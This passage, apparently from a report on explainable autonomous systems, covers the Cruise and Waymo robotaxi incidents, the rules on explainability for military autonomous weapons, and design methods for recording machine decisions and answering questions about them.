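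The software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the taxi to reach a stable stop, or "minimal risk condition", after a crash, which in this case meant pulling over. It set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement enough to make a wheel spin, and the software stopped the taxi in response to the wheel slip. Without that response, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them. The consultants who analysed the crash found no hardware or software failure, so a malfunction could not explain what the taxi did.

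Cruise's account of the crash caused its own scandal. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Early news stories had blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise executives spent the night trying to correct the story. They already had a 14-second video that proved it wrong, but the clip ended before the taxi pulled over. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team, which did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement for reporters saying that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The taxi had stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before it moved again, dragging the pedestrian as it pulled over.

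Remote assistants in Arizona had connected to the taxi within five seconds of the crash, and one later recalled seeing it "already pulling over". But the wider company was first told about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., when an engineer sent a message. More than 100 employees had the information before Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later that day.

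At those briefings, Cruise's staff planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself". It showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging appeared in only one. Connection problems probably spoiled the picture in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise treated a record of what happened as an explanation, counting on officials to notice the second movement and ask about it. Reporters saw even less, because their clip stopped just before the taxi hit the woman.

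On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, saying that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped its public service, recalled its software, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed any regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

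An account from the taxi itself would have been wrong about the most important fact, because the software had not detected the person under the car. It could have reported a side collision, a decision to pull over and an early stop because of a slipping wheel. Even from this, Cruise would have learned that the taxi had moved after the impact at about 9:30 p.m., some six hours before the engineer's message. But the later failures happened when people at Cruise already knew what the taxi had done, and better explanations from the car would not have made them tell the DMV. A regulator that wants to rely on such an account needs a right to receive it unedited.

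### Why robotaxis passed stopped school buses

In 2025 Waymo had to explain why its cars kept driving past school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in all 50 states. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a media report that one of the cars had turned across the front of a bus in Atlanta, near students who were getting off. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA's letter to the company, asked for much more than a crash report contains, including video of each incident synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. NHTSA also wanted a brief explanation of the decision-making behind every collision or potential traffic violation. If the video did not make the driving clear, Waymo had to add any elements of perception or planning that had influenced the decision.

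Waymo gave a reason a week later, when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

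This account identifies the two competing goals and which one prevailed, and traces the error to a change in prediction. However, engineers had to work this out after noticing an increase in incidents. The first known case was on 22 September, and they identified the behaviour in October. By then, police had begun issuing the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. If the first car had reported that it moved off to stop blocking the bus, an engineer might have recognised the mistake from that one case. Video alone would have shown a car passing a bus, which could have had many causes.

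Later events show why a reason for each incident would be useful. Austin's school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the update (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote operator in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

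The conflict of goals in the recall report may have had nothing to do with the January incident. If the car had recorded that it moved because the operator ruled out active signals, investigators would know to examine the exchange with the operator. They would ask what the operator could see on the screen, and whether it made clear that a "No" would send the car past the bus. They would also ask why the car needed help, and whether its own sensors had detected the stop arms. The car's explanation would be a useful start, but investigators could not use it to answer the questions about the operator's screen.

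Later in 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Whether a low crash rate is enough

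When CBS News asked Waymo about the school bus investigation, a spokesperson replied that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. This is the main argument against needing explanations. If a fleet hurts far fewer people than human drivers do, passengers and regulators can rely on that record, as they already do with lifts.

The evidence for Waymo's record is strong. By June 2026, the comparison on Waymo's Safety Impact page covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas.

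| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

To calculate the benchmarks, Waymo's researchers divided police-reported crashes by miles driven in the areas where the company operates. They included only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis used, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drove most. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used much the same method for the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

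The researchers raised the human rate for any reported injury because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. They did not correct the figure for serious injuries. The published percentages imply that Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used reports that NHTSA publishes, so other researchers can check it.

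A person deciding whether to take a Waymo or a ride with an average driver would find these figures more useful than any explanation the car could give. They are less useful to the regulator investigating the school bus incidents. No collision resulted from the behaviour that Waymo described in its recall, so a crash rate could not have revealed the problem until a car hit a child. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo cited its record on pedestrian injuries in the same statement that announced the recall, so the company did not treat its average as sufficient either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop driving if it has proof that its software is breaking road rules. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and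 leaving buses, and Waymo refused.

Cruise's record shows that a short history with few injuries doesn't rule out dangerous behavior. By the company's count, the woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian its cars had injured in more than five million miles. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have a pedestrian-injury crash about every 2.9 million miles, so Cruise's fleet looked better than average even after the crash. The comparison is loose, since the fleets drove in different places and one event is too few for a reliable rate. But other Cruise cars were running the same software, and any of them might have pulled over with a person underneath.

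An average also combines situations that a fleet handles very differently. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. The reduction was 59% for secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision, as Cruise's did. A person injured in one of these crashes wants to know whether the car could have avoided it and who was responsible. Even a perfectly measured average can't answer either question, because the same average could include a blameless crash or one that a simple repair would have prevented.

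Good explanations do not prove that a fleet is safe. A car that crashed every week could give a faithful reason each time. Each explanation covers a single event, so calculating a rate also requires counting the miles between events. A correct explanation also does not guarantee that a repair based on it will work. Waymo's account of the bus fault was specific enough for its engineers to write an update, but only a count of later violations showed that the problem remained.

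## Finding out who needs explanations from a military robot

Suppose an army sends a ground robot to photograph a bridge, but it returns with pictures only of a ford upstream. Its commander asks why it photographed the ford instead. If the robot saw enemy vehicles crossing there, which its orders ranked above the bridge, the commander would send it out again with the same orders. If it used too much battery on soft ground and could no longer reach the bridge, the commander would plan a shorter route. If it mistook a shadow on the road for a barrier, the commander would keep it in the workshop.

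Langley and colleagues took this kind of debriefing as their model. It is about the easiest case a military robot will face, because nobody has died, the robot has come back with its memory intact, and the commander has time for follow-up questions.

### Operators, reviewers and investigators

An operator who supervises the robot during its mission mainly needs to know whether to intervene. A message such as "Leaving the bridge for the ford: vehicles crossing" would be enough. A fuller account could do harm if the operator has five other robots to watch. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat human judgement as a finite resource, and an operator who uses it to read about one robot has less left for the others.

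Operators who must approve each attack need more explanation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. An operator who sees only a box around a vehicle and the word "target" has little basis for that call. The operator also needs to know which features led to the label and whether anything nearby counts against an attack.

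A commander who debriefs a robot wants to know how it ranks its goals so she can decide which tasks to give it next. DARPA's programme included after-action reviews for the same purpose.

A weapons reviewer works before anyone has used the weapon in combat, so there is no action to explain. The reviewer instead asks hypothetical questions, such as whether it would attack a bus parked beside a tank, or what it would do if smoke hid half the target. Explainable agency covers such questions, since the 2017 definition includes describing what the agent would have done in other circumstances. But a reviewer has to approve or reject the weapon for every attack it might make, so she needs answers that hold across many conditions and test results that confirm them.

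An investigator of a suspected unlawful attack asks about a single event, as the commander does, but the answer may send somebody to prison. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian elementary school beside a naval base. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Whatever part software played there, anyone investigating such a strike has to consider whether the attackers had an old map or misidentified the building, whether the weapon missed, and whether someone knew about the school and accepted the risk. If a robot had selected the target, its record could help investigators check the map and the identification. The record could not show what the people who launched the robot knew or intended, which matters most for a criminal charge.

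### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. The directive does not apply to unarmed robots, so it would not require the robot that photographed the ford to explain anything.

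For weapons, the directive calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that personnel must be able to explain the technology, not that the weapon must explain itself. A team with thorough documentation could therefore comply even if its weapon could not answer questions. The rules for the operator's controls come closer to explainable agency. The controls must give clear feedback on the system's status and be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the system will perform. But a display could meet these requirements without showing why the weapon picked one vehicle over another.

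NATO's AI strategy has included a principle called "explainability and traceability" since 2021, and the 2024 revision kept it. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which is "understanding". At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report that the group has moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control" and adopted the new one in the last row below.

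| Text | Operative words | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "explainable by relevant personnel" | People who can explain the technology, with documents and data to support them |
| NATO principle | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Review procedures and documentation, or a system that explains itself |
| UK principle behind JSP 936 | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | People who understand the system and its outputs, helped by features that designers build in |
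| UN experts' wording, 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | People who can judge and control the weapon's use |

None of these phrases requires a weapon to give its own reasons. The British principle comes closest to doing so because it covers a system's outputs as well as its design, and requires the design to include a means of understanding the system. An explainable agent would be one way to comply, but a good display and a well-trained operator might also be enough.

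The texts also differ in how binding they are. The American and British directives bind their own defence ministries, while NATO's principle is a commitment among allies. The UN wording is still a draft. The experts are due to report to a treaty review conference in 2026, but Just Security wrote in July that disagreement over definitions was still a main obstacle to an agreement.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so an update may already have replaced the directive's 2023 wording. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines all four terms. It defines controllability, for example, as the ability to monitor a system's operation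 and outcomes and take corrective action. A weapon could meet all four definitions without explaining its decisions. The advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

Even duties that fall on people are only partly in place. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects,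 and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### What an attacker must be able to defend

The case for stricter requirements on weapons comes from the law of war, much of which is set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, and Directive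 3000.09 requires lawyers to review whether each weapon complies with the law of war.

These rules call for judgements before and during an attack, so a court has to consider what the attacker knew at the time. In 1948 a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, though it convicted him on other charges. He had wrongly believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue him, but the tribunal accepted that the belief was honest given the information he had.

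A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements about targets that the weapon has yet to select. To defend her judgements later, she must have known roughly what it would attack, how often it made mistakes, and what it would do if civilians appeared. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of nearby civilians. It would score well on a test that counted only hits. A faithful explanation of its choices would reveal the problem, as would a test with civilians present, if someone thought to run one.

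Command responsibility also depends on knowledge. Commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a weapon cannot commit a crime, so there is no guilty subordinate. A prosecutor would probably have to show instead that the commander was at fault in using the weapon. If nobody could have predicted what the weapon would do, the commander might escape blame for the attack, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Arguing that launching such a weapon is itself the fault would also require evidence of what the commander could have learned beforehand.

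This legal argument shows that someone must know how a weapon behaves, but not that the weapon must explain itself. A gunner can defend firing an artillery shell by consulting tables of how widely such shells scatter. The comparison with artillery is weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets. A shell's scatter depends on a few physical quantities that engineers can measure, such as range and wind, whereas a target recogniser may respond to mud, shadows, camouflage and untested combinations of these. Explanations are one way to discover what it responds to, and they are most valuable where little testing has been done.

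### Handlers and mission commanders

Wood thinks people can use opaque systems responsibly in war if they act as handlers instead of users. He proposes treating such systems, at first, as comparable to dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, but he has trained with the dog, knows what distracts it, and answers for what it does. Wood grants that the comparison is imperfect, and he expects people eventually to treat these systems as collaborators.

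He follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in separating trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system is sincere and ethical. A regular army unit might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would not, because their missions differ. The proposal therefore requires a handler to know whether the weapon suits the mission as well as whether it works.

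Wood and Rebera add that the person needs good character, trained judgement and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the system does. In their view, no rule book can replace that judgement. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target yet miss a reason to spare him.

For this to work, the weapon must behave in combat much as it did in training, and the handler must have had time to learn its behaviour. The second condition is already hard to meet. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review the previous version. Retraining can change a weapon's behaviour more abruptly than a dog's habits change. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring a new senior review when changes to the algorithms take a weapon outside its earlier approval, but a handler would also need to train with the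 new version.

Hepworth and colleagues object that "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and close supervision, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. They base it on mission command, a way armies already direct people, with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the outcome she wants and the risk she will accept. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that outcome within her limits. This suits robots that lose radio contact, because a commander can delegate without watching every movement.

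Mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders, and on limits that they can recognise and obey. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a bridge to stop a convoy will leave the bridge standing if the convoy surrenders, but a robot that stores only the bridge's coordinates will still destroy it. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this difficulty. When they compare machines with the principles of mission command, their answer for several principles is "Yes and No", depending on the context.

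### A swarm outside its tested conditions

Just Security describes a situation that would be hard for a handler or a mission commander. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks in the area, or whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the swarm attacks unlawfully.

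To make the case harder, suppose engineers tested the swarm only against tanks on open ground. The tanks in this case have driven into a village where farmers keep tractors under tarpaulins, and the operator has lost contact with the swarm.

Suppose too that the handler saw the swarm make no mistaken attacks in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The trials are good evidence that the rate is below about 1% in similar conditions, but almost no evidence about how the swarm treats tractors under tarpaulins. A sensible handler would keep the swarm away from the village, which is the kind of restraint Wood and Rebera want soldiers to show. But the handler released the swarm before the tanks moved. Wood and Rebera concede that users of an opaque system may be unable to set suitable limits because they don't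 know what mistakes it could make, and that once such a weapon is out of radio range, nobody may be able to stop a mistaken attack.

A mission commander could do better by deciding before launch what the swarm should do if the formation broke up. She might allow attacks only within one square kilometre, for 15 minutes, and only on tanks that are still close together. If any of these conditions was not met, the swarm would turn back. The directive similarly requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits to stop or ask the operator for further input, so a weapon without radio contact would have to stop.

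This works only if the swarm can detect that it has reached a limit. It can easily check its position against a map, but to check that an object is a tank it needs the recogniser, which nobody has tested in a village. If three tractors stand close together and the recogniser labels them tanks, the swarm will attack them, and its software will record no breach of its orders.

An explanation during the attack would not have saved the farmers either, because nobody could have received it. An explanation beforehand could have helped, because a reviewer might have asked what the swarm counts as a formation and which features make it label something a tank. An explanation afterwards could help locate the fault. The record might show that the swarm mistook the tractors for the original tanks, which would suggest a fault in the recogniser, or that it gave up on the formation and began a new search,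 which would suggest a fault in the orders or the planner. Different people may be responsible for each.

Wood and Hepworth's group are right that soldiers can responsibly use a weapon that does not explain each attack as it happens, if its limits hold and the conditions resemble the tests. But neither position removes the need for explanations before and after a mission. Mission command itself includes monitoring and assessing progress, and a lieutenant who departs from the plan expects to have to explain why.

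### Lost radios, short deadlines and secrets

Radio contact is often the first thing a military robot loses. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones whose software could adjust their flight path if they lost the pilot's signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets by itself where jamming blocks radio control. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its memory, so there can be no debriefing like the one about the ford. To leave any account, it must transmit a short record before impact or pass one to another drone that will return. Transmitting is risky because the enemy can trace a radio signal to its source.

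A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles also has no time to read reasons for each interception. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons used for this kind of defense from senior review, provided they target only objects such as missiles. American planners expect the pace to increase. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reports, although a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

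Reviewers may also have to hurry. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on anti-drone weapons, under which lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). A new version followed in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough to review a radar-guided gun with a long record, but with a learned system that recognises its own targets, reviewers would have little time to ask it hypothetical questions and check the answers.

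Explanations can also help an enemy. If a captured robot's memory shows that it identifies tanks by their gun barrels, enemy crews will cover their barrels. Designers can encrypt the memory or have the robot erase it on capture, but erasing it may destroy the only evidence of an unlawful attack. A safer design would have the robot send the army an encrypted copy whenever it had a communications link, and erase only what the army had already received.

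Secrecy then limits who can read that copy. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes a similar reluctance to discuss the reviews that the directive requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked officials to make those reviews transparent and to limit their use of waivers, which the directive allows for urgent military need. It also pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. An army investigating its own attack may therefore be the only body to see the weapon's account.

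Congress has considered requiring a little more disclosure, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in July. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and to share details of its safety tests. Lawmakers would then learn of an incident, but they could learn the weapon's reasons only if its designers had made it record them.

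## Recording decisions and answering questions from the record

Suppose an army's driverless supply vehicle can reach a forward base by two roads. Its planner scores each route as the journey time in minutes plus 200 times the probability of an attack, then picks the route with the lowest score. Route A takes 40 minutes and has an attack probability of 0.15, so it scores 40 + 200 × 0.15 = 70. Route B takes 55 minutes and has an attack probability of 0.02, so it scores 59, and the vehicle takes it. That evening its commander, who knows that A is shorter, asks why the vehicle did not go that way.

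Langley divides the task of explaining a decision into four steps. The agent has to generate the material for an explanation while it is deciding, store it, retrieve the part relevant to a question, and communicate that part in a form the listener understands.

Generation requires the designers to make the planner save the losing options too. The planner has to score both routes to compare them, but route-finding software often keeps only the best route it has found so far. It would discard A's score as soon as it found B's, and by evening the vehicle could report only that B had scored 59. With both options saved, the stored record might look like this.

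| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 08:00, depot |
| Goal | Deliver supplies to the forward base |
| Rule for choosing | Lowest value of minutes + 200 × probability of attack |
| Route A | 40 minutes, probability 0.15, score 70 |
| Route B | 55 minutes, probability 0.02, score 59 |
| Choice | Route B |
| Sources | Times from the map of 1 May, probabilities from the intelligence report of 3 May |
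| Expectations | Bridge on Route B open, arrival at 08:55 |
| Software | Planner version 4.2 |

The last three rows are there to answer later questions, such as where the figure of 0.15 came from or whether the same software would make the same choice again. The planner did not need them to choose a route.

Retrieval depends on how the designers index the record. The commander asks about a route the vehicle did not take, so the software must be able to search by rejected option as well as by time. Otherwise it would have to look through a day of small decisions about speed and steering.

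Langley wants the vehicle's answers to include no more detail than the reasons require. "Route B was 15 minutes slower than Route A, but I put the chance of an attack at 2% instead of 15%" would be enough. The vehicle can leave out the map date and the version number until somebody asks for them.

### Why not Route A?

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, warn against answers that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal." They argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that she thinks the system has and she lacks. Often she already has another action in mind.

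A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Researchers call the alternative in the question a foil. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) write in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that a good answer should let the listener verify that the foil would not solve the problem, or would be no better than the plan the agent chose. If a vehicle chose route B, the question "Why B?" has every other plan as its foil, while "Why not A?" has only route A, so the vehicle can leave out everything the two routes have in common.

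The commander can verify the choice from the scores, but she would learn more from knowing what would have changed it. Route A wins if

$$40 + 200p < 59, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < 0.095.$$

The vehicle can therefore add that it would have taken A if it had estimated the chance of an attack there at below 9.5%. The commander then doesn't need to know the exact risk to judge the choice. If she thinks the true risk is 12%, she disagrees with the vehicle's estimate but not with its choice. If a patrol has just told her that the risk is nearer 5%, she knows the vehicle should have taken A.

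She may also ask about a route that is not in the record, such as a farm track she used last year. Fox and colleagues propose that the planner follow its own plan up to the point where the person would have chosen differently, insert her choice, and plan the rest of the journey from there. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) similarly treats such a question as a temporary constraint on the planning problem.

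The planner can defeat the purpose of this exercise by undoing her choice, for example by driving onto the farm track, turning round and taking Route B. Designers can forbid it to return to the point where she intervened, but it may still rejoin its original plan a few steps later. In that case the answer can compare the two stretches by the measure the planner uses to rank routes. If the track is a dead end, the planner may find no plan at all, though a failed search does not always prove that none exists.

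A faithful answer has to make clear that this calculation is new. If the vehicle never considered the farm track, it should say "I did not consider the farm track, but it would have scored 80" rather than falsely claim "I rejected the farm track because it scored 80." The difference matters to an engineer because failing to consider the track points to a gap in the map or the search.

Some disagreements are about what to measure. On time alone, A is better by 15 minutes. Fox and colleagues accept that a planner may respond that it used a different standard, as long as its plan really is better by that standard. The commander can then address the actual disagreement, which is how many minutes a reduction in risk is worth.

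### When a bridge closes

At 08:15 the supply vehicle's camera shows that a bridge on Route B, which its plan depends on, has collapsed. Fox and colleagues describe how ROSPlan, a system for running planners on robots, detects such problems. After planning, it lists the facts and objects on which the planned actions depend. It then checks new information against this list and notifies the planner if anything on it has changed. The collapsed bridge therefore triggers a new plan, whereas a fallen tree on Route A would not, because the current plan doesn't depend on that route.

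The vehicle now has two options. (Assume that the road it has already driven is safe.)

| Option at 08:15 | Minutes to the base | Probability of attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at a ford downstream | 60 | 0.06 | 72 |
| Go back and take Route A | 15 + 40 = 55 | 0.15 | 85 |

The vehicle takes the ford and adds a second entry to its record, linked to the first. The new entry contains the original expectation, the camera image that contradicted it, and both options with their scores. If the commander asks why the vehicle left its route, it can reply, "I expected the bridge on Route B to be open. At 08:15 I saw that it had collapsed. Crossing at the ford scored 72 and going back for Route A scored 85."

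She might then ask what the vehicle should have done in hindsight. The whole journey by way of the ford took 75 minutes and scored 87. If the vehicle had known about the bridge at 08:00, it would have taken A for a score of 70. So B was the right choice given the information it had, although A would have been better. The vehicle can give both answers only if it kept a record of what it believed at 08:00.

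People who see something unexpected may also ask why an agent did not replan. If a tractor held the vehicle up for five minutes, for example, the vehicle could answer that the delay changed none of the facts its plan depended on.

### Rerunning a decision to find its reasons

The supply vehicle's first choice depended on four numbers, so its designers could easily decide what to store. A fighter pilot's decision to fire may depend on dozens of facts, and the designers of a simulated pilot may not know in advance which ones matter. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, addresses this problem with Debrief, a program that stores the situation in which the simulated pilot made a decision and later works out the reasons by making the decision again.

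During a mission, Debrief saves each decision that its builders have marked as explainable, along with any changes in the pilot's picture of the situation since the previous entry. Afterwards, a person selects a statement such as "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asks for an explanation. Debrief rebuilds the situation, disconnects the decision-making software from the simulator and checks that the software chooses the same action. It then removes one fact at a time and reruns the decision. If removing a fact changes the software's choice, that fact was a reason for the original decision.

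Debrief needed seven reruns to explain the decision to use weapons. Two established that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five identified which facts about it mattered. One such fact was that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. When the user asked why the pilot believed that, Debrief answered that the aircraft was hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that a radar plane had confirmed the identification. The program also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in slightly different circumstances.

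Debrief's reasons deserve more confidence than a plausible story because they come from experiments on the software that made the decision. But they leave out most of how that software worked. A typical mission activated more than 6,000 of the simulated pilot's rules, while Debrief stored a few hundred items and could explain 66 types of event. Johnson reports that US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, though he gives no figures. They often wanted to know why the simulated pilot believed something, so he added that type of question.

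Debrief could miss a reason that depended on the absence of a fact. If the pilot held its fire because nobody had confirmed the target, there might be no stored fact to remove. Developers could avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". Removing facts one at a time can also hide redundant reasons. If either of two radar reports would have been enough to justify firing, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Developers who use this method should therefore also remove facts in pairs or larger groups.

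Ten years later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described a simpler approach they had built into Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which an army officer leads about 120 simulated soldiers. The software logs every shot, every task it assigns and every change to a unit, which can produce tens of thousands of entries in a mission. After the battle, the officer can click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon: its mission, mission status, organisation, numbers and ammunition. The software answers by filling in a sentence template from the log.

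None of the five questions begins with "why". Langley wrote that both Johnson's agents and van Lent's answered counterfactual questions, but van Lent and colleagues state that theirs ran no "what if" simulations. Their system could report that a platoon would secure the perimeter of a building and then assault it, but it could not explain why the perimeter came first, because the game's developers had programmed the order without including the reason. Swartout had found the same gap in medical software two decades earlier. Van Lent and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to his, in which a planner would derive each tactic from basic principles and keep the derivation.

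Early versions of the game also answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep officers' attention on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match US Army doctrine. Removing answers that reveal a fault may be sensible in a training game on a tight schedule, but a buyer of a real military robot should ask whether its makers have removed any questions it could once answer, and why.

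### What recorders keep

Accident investigators have used recordings for longer. Flight data recorders arrived in 1958, and those on modern aircraft store more than 1,000 measurements. Road vehicles have event data recorders, which typically keep a few seconds of readings around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. The engineering body IEEE first published a standard for them in 2004. If the supply vehicle had hit the bridge, its recorder would show its speed and when it braked, but nothing about Route A.

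In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft standard for a recorder that would also cover decisions. They call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. It records time-stamped data from the robot's sensors, motors and control software. One field holds a code for the robot's decision and a short reason. In their example, a robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected".

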